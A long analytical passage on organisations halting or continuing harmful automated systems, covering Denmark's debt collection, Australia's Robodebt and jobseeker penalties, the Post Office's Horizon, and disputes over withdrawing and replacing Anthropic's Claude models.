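The halt directly reduced the money coming in. Skatteministeriet's *Offentlige restancer*, the tax ministry's report for the end of 2015, says SKAT had been collecting 450 to 500 million kroner a month, and that this fell to an average of 66 million from October to December. The loss was around 400 million a month, about a quarter of the monthly rise in debt. Some of this money was only delayed, because SKAT was also holding 577 million in payments it had not yet matched to valid debts.

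Debt was also rising fast before the halt. It rose from 71.9 billion kroner at the end of June 2015 to 74.2 billion at the end of August, more than a billion a month, while EFI was still collecting. Much of the year's increase came from old business debts that had built up in another tax system and were only then reaching EFI. Interest also added to the total. The ministry thought debtors could afford to pay less than a third of what they owed, so the increase in debt overstated the lost revenue.

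| Loss or increase in debt | Amount in kroner | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower collection, October to December 2015 | About 400 million a month | The halt |
| Debts found to have expired by mistake | 902 million in 2013, 1.3 billion in 2014, 458 million in 2015 | Faulty systems and records; SKAT blamed EFI for 333 million of the 2013 figure |
| Rise in business tax debts during 2015 | 6.0 billion | Mostly the delayed transfer of old debts |
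| Rise in interest on tax debts in collection during 2015 | 2.0 billion | Unpaid debt from before and after the halt |

This division of costs is only approximate. Lauritzen and Monefeldt (2015), answering for the tax ministry, told parliament's finance committee that nobody could isolate EFI's effect on the total debt. The two kinds of cost also overlap, because some of the cost of halting came from the fault. After the halt, SKAT could collect only debts that it had confirmed were still valid, and EFI's bad records slowed the checks. The same number of caseworkers would have collected more with clean records. A fallback therefore needs reliable records as well as people who know the work.

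In November 2015, Parliament reduced the damage by postponing the expiry of debts until at least 21 November 2021, which turned much of the potential loss into a delay. A similar change in the law could not help the benefits office, because its tenants need their money on a particular Thursday, while the state can wait for a parking fine.

Debt collection recovered before the technology did. By 2017 SKAT was collecting 520 million kroner a month, more than before the halt, partly by withholding tax refunds from people in debt, according to DKNyt's *Borgernes gæld til det offentlige vokser fortsat*. The total debt still kept growing, to 104.3 billion kroner.

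The ministry had hoped to have a first version of the replacement system, PSRM, early in 2017, but it came into use only in 2019. The new debt collection agency, Gældsstyrelsen, reported that PSRM then held 12 billion of the 135 billion kroner owed, and that 123 billion was still in the older system, DMI. In 2022 the agency collected 12.6 billion kroner, 5.2 billion of it through PSRM, according to The Local.

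In this case, DMI comes closest to compulsory continuation. Accenture had advised Denmark to discontinue it along with EFI, but DMI still held the records of citizens' debts in 2025, when the agency connected it to a new website, *Mit gældsoverblik*. Denmark had stopped the automated decisions within a day, but ten years later it still needed DMI to keep the records.

This also harmed people with faulty debts. Gældsstyrelsen's *In case of debt collection errors* says that the agency reviewed payments made from September 2013 to September 2015 on debts that might already have expired, but reopened cases on its own initiative only if they involved at least 3,000 kroner. Other people wanted to pay their debts but could not. In June 2026 the tax minister announced that the agency would write off 6.3 million small, faulty debts worth 775 million kroner, and said some people had been unable to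 pay theirs for more than ten years, Transportnyhederne reported. In November 2026 the state was still preparing to repay millions to people and companies that might have paid debts they did not owe, according to B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig usikkerhed om gæld* (2026).

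## People who could stop a process and do not

Denmark's tax authority switched off its automated debt-collection system when almost nobody was ready to do the work by hand. Other organisations have kept a harmful process running even though stopping it would have been far easier than in Denmark. In some, the operator trusted the system too much or thought overruling it was riskier than going along with it. In others, the managers who had chosen the system kept defending it.

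### The person at the controls

Airline pilots are about as able to stop a process as anyone. An aircraft coming in to land should be at the right speed, rate of descent and settings by a fixed height, often 1,000 feet. If it is not, the approach is unstable, and under company rules the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Crews have the authority to do this, have practised it, and can fall back on a second approach. Yet they go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation.

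Most of the other 97% end in an ordinary landing, so pilots learn that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. Going around also has risks, since about one in ten reported go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. The study proposed revising the criteria so that crews would take them more seriously. The 3% therefore measures how often pilots follow the rule, and some of those who broke it may have judged the landing correctly. Still, the low figure suggests that authority, practice and a fallback may not be enough to make people stop.

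An official who checks an algorithm's decisions has a harder job than the pilot, because no instrument shows that a decision is wrong. People in this position are prone to *automation bias*, a tendency to defer to an automated system and look less closely at the evidence. A clerk at the benefits office can therefore make an error of omission, by missing a wrongful cut because the software raised no alert, or an error of commission, by sending out a cut even though the payslips in the file contradict it.

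*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence that automation bias affects experts too and persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right.

Governments nevertheless rely on such people as a safeguard. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the type of oversight.

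| What the policy asks for | Documents | Why Green thinks it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An official who approves everything is enough to satisfy the rule. A right to human review helps only after the harm, and only people who know to ask |
| Human discretion to overrule the machine | 14 | People are bad at telling which outputs are wrong, so they overrule good advice and accept bad advice |
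| "Meaningful" human oversight | 7 | No policy defines it. Explanations, which should help reviewers understand the output, can make them trust wrong advice more |

Green concludes that these policies not only fail to help but also do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but let judges use its risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green wants the agency to prove first that the algorithm is fit for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers still treat a human reviewer as the default safeguard.

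How often officials overrule an algorithm varies widely. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and clerks changed the category in fewer than 1 case in 100, according to Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz's *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Spanish police kept the computer's score in about 95% of cases when assessing the danger to women who had reported violent partners, according to Eticas's *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Judges in Kentucky overruled the state's risk tool much more often. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson calculated that they would have released about 90% of defendants without money bail if they had followed the tool, but they released 29% on those terms at the first bail decision.

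More overruling does not mean better oversight. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges in an American court system did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Green's sources include a similar exception, a child-protection office in Pennsylvania where staff caught many of the algorithm's errors. Some people can therefore oversee an algorithm well, but a policy that only requires a human overseer does not establish whether that person is one of them. These findings concern simple scoring tools, and people may treat advice from a language model differently.

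Even a good override only rejects the result in one case, without stopping the process. A clerk who quietly corrects every fifth-payday error helps those tenants, but may also prevent the complaints that would have led the director to act.

Operators also take the blame for decisions they did not make. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief called the case sloppy investigative work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that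 absorbs the force of a crash.

Fear of blame probably discourages clerks from overruling software more than it encourages them to check it. A clerk who overrules the software and is wrong must explain the decision alone, while one who follows it can at least cite its output. A right to stop work without punishment would reduce that fear, but it would not help a clerk who cannot see the error.

### Managers and failing projects

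Psychologists have a well-known explanation for why a director who can see the error may still carry on. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a company with two divisions. Half chose which division should get 10 million dollars for research, and the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did either well or badly. Finally, they divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions.

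Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about 13 million dollars. The other three groups gave it roughly 8 to 9 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, arguing that people put more into their own failing choice because withdrawing would mean admitting they had been wrong. This pattern is called *escalation of commitment*.

Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, made seven comparisons with 365 people and found little evidence of the effect in marketing decisions. Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that people responsible for the original decision tend to escalate more. The effect is probably real but depends on the situation, and experiments in which students divide imaginary money don't test how people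 act when their careers are at risk.

Mark Keil studied escalation, or continued commitment to a failing project, in real software projects. *Pulling the Plug* (1995) describes a computer maker that spent more than a decade on an expert system its sales staff hardly used. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30 to 40% of such projects involve some escalation. Of the explanations they tested, the tendency to continue a project because it seems nearly finished best distinguished escalated projects from others. Managers' need to justify their earlier decisions therefore explains only part of escalation, and replacing the manager who chose the system may not be enough to end it.

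### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a government-scale example of all this. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, used an automated system to look for people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for the whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

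Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The system spreads her yearly earnings evenly, which puts her income at 1,000 dollars in each of them, and treats the resulting 13,000 dollars as undeclared. If she cannot explain the difference, perhaps because the payslips are five years old, she owes the government money. The fault resembles the one in the benefits office, since both systems mishandle the timing of wages, but here the method itself was unlawful.

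Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks the plan was on its way to Cabinet in a paper that omitted averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The plan was part of a package that was supposed to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years.

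After that, several people and institutions had a chance to stop the scheme.

| When | Who could have acted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2015 | Ministers and officials could have changed the law or dropped averaging | The proposal went to Cabinet without the legal warning |
| 2015 to 2019 | Tribunal members could cancel the debts of people who appealed | They rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the department went on using it for everybody else |
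| January 2017 | Human Services could have left the system off once it had paused it | It resumed after a favourable report from the Ombudsman in April |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have reported that averaging was unlawful | Social Services officials gave the Ombudsman a false account of the legal advice |
| 2018 | Social Services could have acted on new advice from an outside law firm | It left the advice in draft |
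| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, could say whether averaging was lawful | The Solicitor-General said it was not, and the scheme ended in November |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that Human Services suspended the Robodebt system in January 2017 while it dealt with problems in how the scheme treated people. The department had both the means and the authority to stop the system. Stopping would have delayed some revenue, but nobody would have missed a rent payment. Robodebt was therefore not a case of compulsory continuation, and looks much more like the incidents in which Perez found a way to stop the process that nobody used.

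A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by the start of 2017. It also described how people kept bad news from spreading. The two departments did not share their legal advice, which Lawyers Weekly calls one of their most significant failings. Human Services paid the consultancy PwC for a report on the scheme but never received it. Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in 2016, used information about benefit recipients in the media in a way that discouraged criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

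The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

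Escalation of commitment explains some of this. Officials who had put together the 2015 proposal were still there to defend it in 2017, and admitting the fault would have exposed what they had left out. But Tudge defended the scheme too, although he had not chosen it. Ministers had promised savings, and a newcomer may be as reluctant to break such a promise as the person who made it. The Royal Commission described a sense of pressure that passed down through the management of both departments.

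The judgment of Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* now makes the sums fairly clear. The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people, an average of around 4,000 dollars each. It collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and deducting money from their benefits. A summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024) records that in 2020 the government reduced the debts to zero and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

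The first court settlement, in 2021, was worth 112 million dollars. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents the victims' lawyers had never seen, and in June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, including 475 million in compensation. It covers some relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a debt, and Beach wrote that many such cases are documented. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars, well above the savings ministers had hoped for.

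### Automated penalties for jobseekers

Another Australian system was breaking the law while the Royal Commission was at work. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018 and is mostly automated, jobseekers collect demerits if they miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. After enough demerits they lose a week's benefit, then two weeks', and then the whole payment, which they cannot claim again for four weeks.

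Until 2022, Australian law required the government to cut or cancel the payment of anyone who kept missing obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which meant they had to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. Nobody changed the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had their payments cancelled unlawfully in this way. The employment department had developed the new law itself, but had not consulted properly with its own operational staff or with Services Australia, which makes the payments.

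The head of the department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. Another 45 people still lost their payments automatically under a different section of the act, because the department did not pause cancellations under that section until late September. The department formally told the Ombudsman in December. The Ombudsman criticised a "significant delay" between the discovery of the error and the pause.

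As in Robodebt, an automated process departed from the law, hurt people with very little money, and kept running after officials had found the fault. But this time the error seems to have begun as an oversight, and the department stopped the process without a court case and reported the problem itself. There were also far fewer unlawful decisions. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, came out in 2025, and the department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations addressed to it the same day, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

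The pause lasted more than two years, so the benefits system could evidently do without these cancellations. They resumed on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) says the government cancelled over 80,000 payments under these rules in the year before the pause. That is far more than 964, presumably because it includes cancellations under other sections and ones that nobody has found unlawful. The campaigners say important questions about the system remain unanswered, and their *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that the minister would not say she was confident it was lawful. Wardley's *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* (2026) reports that a union of unemployed workers joined protests across the state of Victoria.

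The Ombudsman had advised the head of the department not to restart the system until satisfied that the errors were fixed and that cancellations would be lawful. That leaves the decision with the department that made the original mistake. The restarted system may be sound and its critics too cautious, but the critics cannot check this themselves before people lose money.

### Campaigns to end an algorithm

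People outside an organisation can sometimes make it stop. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, examined 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against, 24 of which their owners had abandoned in at least one place. They divide the campaigns into six phases, which may overlap or repeat:

- **Discovery:** people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh's police had been trying out a crime-prediction tool for over a year before the public knew.
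- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home-care nurses filled in assessments to estimate what a planned algorithm would do to 1,200 patients.
- **Dissemination:** the criticism reaches a wider audience, through the press, social media or protests.
- **Dialogue:** the owner responds, often with a denial. An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
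- **Decision:** the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the algorithm, keep it or end it.
- **Death:** the owner stops using the algorithm, and the people it harmed seek redress.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Publicity seems to have worked quickly. Oregon had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press investigation. Courts took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

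Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether an algorithm was abandoned. Algorithms in consumer products were abandoned faster than those that governments used on people who might not know about them. Early public notice, outside access for testing, visible criticism and receptive lawmakers all made abandonment more likely. The owner's reason for wanting the algorithm also mattered, because critics could attack a stated purpose such as cutting care budgets. The last factor was how many other processes depended on the algorithm. A chatbot is easy to withdraw, but withdrawing an algorithm from a bureaucracy may leave work that nobody is ready to do.

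Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, would receive. Many lost hours, and no one in the state government could explain why. One person who lost hours wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. State officials resisted, and stopped using the algorithm only three years later, after a state court ruled against it. They then scrambled to build a new process and train people to assess needs.

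Arkansas paid 460,000 dollars to three people who had sued. Hundreds of others whose care it had cut got nothing, and the organisation that developed the algorithm did not have to contribute. The scramble suggests that the state would have found it difficult to stop using the algorithm, at least at first. But it had three years to train assessors, so a lack of them does not explain the whole delay.

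Most owners who stopped an algorithm left its earlier decisions in place, though British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had given to school leavers. Products also stayed on sale after a customer dropped them. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction program PredPol, its maker changed the company's name and kept selling the program.

The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to study, which favours well-publicised campaigns, and stopped adding cases when they no longer found new themes. They also relied on public sources, so an owner that dropped an algorithm because it was losing money could appear to have listened to its critics.

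### When carrying on is reasonable

A manager could object that all these stories are told with hindsight. Systems attract complaints whether or not they are faulty, and a director who halted a system at every complaint would do a lot of harm. Michael Bowen made a similar point about the laboratory research in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered* (1987). Staw's students did not know whether the failing division was hopeless or only short of money, so those who gave it more may have been making a sensible bet. Persistence alone is therefore not evidence of bias, but this does not explain why students who had made the first choice themselves gave more than those who had not, since both groups saw the same results.

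An invented example shows how much the evidence matters. Suppose that one in five systems like the benefits office's has a serious fault. One kind of warning appears in 80% of faulty systems and 30% of sound ones, and a second warning is independent of the first. Carrying on with a faulty system costs 6 million euros and halting costs 3 million. The office can also pay 100,000 euros for a quick inquiry that establishes whether there is a fault, and halt only if there is one.

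| Warnings so far | Chance of a fault | Expected cost of carrying on (million euros) | Cost of halting now (million euros) | Expected cost of inquiring first (million euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 64% | 3.84 | 3.0 | 2.02 |

After one warning, the director would be right to prefer carrying on to halting, but after two, halting is better. An inquiry is better than either in every row of the table, so unclear evidence can justify delaying a halt but not failing to investigate. This holds only if the inquiry is cheap and quick, as it would be for the payday error but not for a harm that takes years to appear.

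Somebody at Human Services who knew only of the Ombudsman's favourable report could reasonably have thought in mid-2017 that the scheme was lawful. The officials who had misled the Ombudsman could not, because they had helped to create that impression. The government needed only a legal opinion to settle the question, and it could have asked the Solicitor-General for one in 2014. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. That would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft, but it would not help when nobody asks for advice. The people who chose a system have the most to lose from asking whether it is lawful, so somebody who did not choose it also needs the power to ask.

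## Customers, contracts and public duties that hold a process in place

Australia could end Robodebt without cutting off anyone who relied on it. Many other automated processes have users who would suffer if the process stopped, or run on another company's software. Because of these outside parties, stopping a process can be illegal, harmful, or impossible without their help.

| What holds the process in place | What would release the organisation | How it might look in the benefits office |
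| --- | --- | --- |
| A legal duty to pay or supply | Another way to meet the duty, or a change in the law | The law says that every entitled household must get its money on time |
| A service contract | The customer's consent, or payment for breaking the contract | The office also calculates awards for a neighbouring town, under a contract that runs until next year |
| Users who cannot switch | Somebody else who can serve them | Tenants cannot claim from a rival office |
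| A supplier that holds the data or code | A copy that the organisation can run itself, or the supplier's cooperation | The software company runs the model and stores the past decisions |

A legal duty of this kind normally requires a result, not a particular method. But without its caseworkers the benefits office can pay people on time only by using the software, so switching off the model would break the law for every household on the next payday. Keeping it running also breaks the law, because weekly earners get less than they are entitled to. Since the office will breach its duty to pay either way, the director has to decide which breach is worse and how soon the office can end it.

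### Horizon and Fujitsu

The British Post Office still uses a system that a court found faulty in 2019. The system, Horizon, is ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Japanese company Fujitsu runs it, and it has kept the accounts of post office branches since 1999. Its errors made money seem to be missing from branches, and courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves.

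The Post Office could have prevented the worst of this without replacing Horizon. Its staff chose to treat the system's figures as evidence of theft, but they could have refused to act on those figures while branches kept using the software to serve customers. The wrongful convictions ended by 2015 and Horizon is still running, so the branches could evidently stay open without the prosecutions. Compulsory continuation applies only to the later problem of removing the software.

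The Post Office first tried to build its own replacement for Horizon, called NBIT, which it announced in about 2021. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that NBIT was not going to be ready by March 2025, so the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract by a year. The Post Office then gave up on NBIT and offered outside companies contracts worth £492 million. It later extended Fujitsu's contract again, to March 2027, for £47 million, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. A government spokesperson blamed past under-investment and said postmasters needed tools to serve their customers in the meantime.

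Although no contract seems to have obliged it to, the Post Office renewed its Horizon contract with Fujitsu because its branches would otherwise have had no working system. That dependence put Fujitsu in a strong position to raise the price, but there is no clear sign that it did. Fujitsu's Horizon contracts since 1999 come to £2.44 billion, or about £94 million a year, which is twice the price of the latest extension. The comparison is rough because the earlier contracts probably covered more work.

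The Post Office chose Accenture to take over the running of Horizon, and chose One View Commerce, an American retail software company, to supply its replacement. شبكة الطيف الإخبارية's *تم طرد فوجيتسو أخيرًا من مكتب البريد في صفقات استبدال Horizon*, an Arabic version of a Computer Weekly story, reports that the Post Office's chief technology officer expected Fujitsu to leave 8 to 12 months after the signing and Horizon to be gone by 2030. Accenture first has to learn the system from Fujitsu and take on some of Fujitsu's key people. On that timetable, the Post Office may still be using Horizon about three years after Fujitsu leaves.

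On 30 June 2026 the Post Office put off, for the third time, signing the deal to replace Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). Even if it had signed the next day, Fujitsu would have left between March and July 2027, but the current extension ends on 31 March, so another extension looks likely. In late 2026, seven years after the court ruling, the branches still depended on Horizon.

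Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that by May 2026 taxpayers had paid more than £1.5 billion in redress and Fujitsu had paid nothing, although its European head had told Parliament in 2024 that it was "morally obligated" to contribute. Fujitsu has volunteered not to bid for work from new government customers. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports that it still seeks renewals from existing ones, including a £61 million contract for a system that handles self-assessment tax returns. The pause on bidding therefore doesn't cover existing customers, who would find it hardest to leave.

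### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Post Office has spent years trying to leave its supplier. In June 2026, customers of the AI company Anthropic lost access to two models in one evening. Anthropic had released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

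Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios headline saying the company had 90 minutes.

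The directive has not been published, and Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It obeyed the directive but argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. This account comes from a company defending its product, and the government has not published evidence that could be used to check it.

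The halt was technically easy for Anthropic. Customers reached the models through its service, so it could cut them all off at once without a fallback. Its customers, however, had to find another way to do the work they were using the models for. Programs that relied on Fable began to receive error messages, according to *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, from the technology site devtake. The site advised developers to switch to older Claude models that the order did not cover. That works only if the older model is good enough for the job, which a careful customer would want to test first.

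The withdrawal was a mild test of sudden stopping because the public had used Fable for only three days, hardly long enough for organisations to dismiss staff or forget how to do the work. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but a model can be available to that many people before many of them depend on it. Had they used it for three years, the same 90 minutes could have left a benefits office unable to decide its claims. The provider would also find such a halt harder to order, because it would know how many people it was about to harm. How easily a popular model can be switched off is therefore a poor guide to whether its provider will do it. The same problem affects developers' own pauses.

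The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. It began restoring access on 30 June and released Fable worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had to comply so crudely that Americans lost the models too, which caused much of the disruption. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says developers and their customers should now consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive for Americans, but the government might then issue one more readily.

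### The Pentagon's seven-month exit from Claude

In the opposite kind of dispute, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to supply more than the company was willing to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out certain uses. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

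On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the department and others like it six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth also announced that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months.

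The government was thus expelling a supplier while telling it to keep supplying. By then it had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. As far as the record shows, it never had to carry out the President's threat either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

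The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement. In early March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The department had completed about two-thirds of the change by June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. After the August deadline passed, a government lawyer gave 30 September as the target, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still moving classified work to other models on 11 September.

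On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites people who said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play". The department took 220 days to stop using them, even though it wanted to stop and had contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

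The department called Claude an unacceptable risk and then used it through seven months of conflict. This looks like compulsory continuation, but the department may have carried on partly because it was not very worried. One of its stated fears was that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. If officials believed that, they must have depended heavily on Claude to keep using it, but the court found little reason to believe it. The department tested each model before using it, and Anthropic could not change or shut down the copies it had delivered, or see what the department asked them. Two days after an under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote a memo describing Anthropic as hostile, he told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

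An organisation that phases out a system may still sincerely think it is dangerous but judge that removing it overnight would be worse, as Denmark's consultants did with the debt-collection system. A six-month phase-out is reasonable for a moderate risk, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage in the middle of a war.

The dispute also shows that a provider cannot always stop its model easily. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening, but it could not turn off the copies of Claude on the department's systems. It could limit their use only by contract, and it could not directly check whether the department kept to the terms.

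Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this law covers a supplier who "manipulates" a product even without bad motives, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of reviewing every use of Claude.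 Judge Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

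If the September ruling stands, it may discourage providers from keeping a way to stop their own systems. National Law Review points out that the government could now treat a software company as a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. The power to halt a model is useful when the model turns out to be dangerous, but it also threatens customers who depend on the model, so a provider that wants military contracts might give it up.

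### Unlawful rules that stay in force

When an American court finds that a government agency acted unlawfully, it normally cancels the agency's decision (*vacatur*). If cancelling the decision would do too much damage, the court sometimes sends it back to the agency to correct and leaves it in force in the meantime, which is called *remand without vacatur*.

In the California case, the government asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to leave the agency's decision in force even if it was unlawful. The court explained that whether to do so depends on how serious the agency's errors are and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. It cited a 2012 case in which another court left an unlawful environmental decision in force because cancelling it would have been "economically disastrous" and could have caused regional blackouts. Courts have also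 left national security designations in force when the only errors were procedural.

Judge Lin refused because the errors concerned the substance of the law and the government had not shown that cancelling the designation would harm anyone. She had suspended it more than five months earlier, which gave the government plenty of time to notice any harm. A temporary halt can thus provide evidence about whether a permanent one would cause harm. Australia's two-year pause in cancelling jobseekers' payments also provided such evidence.

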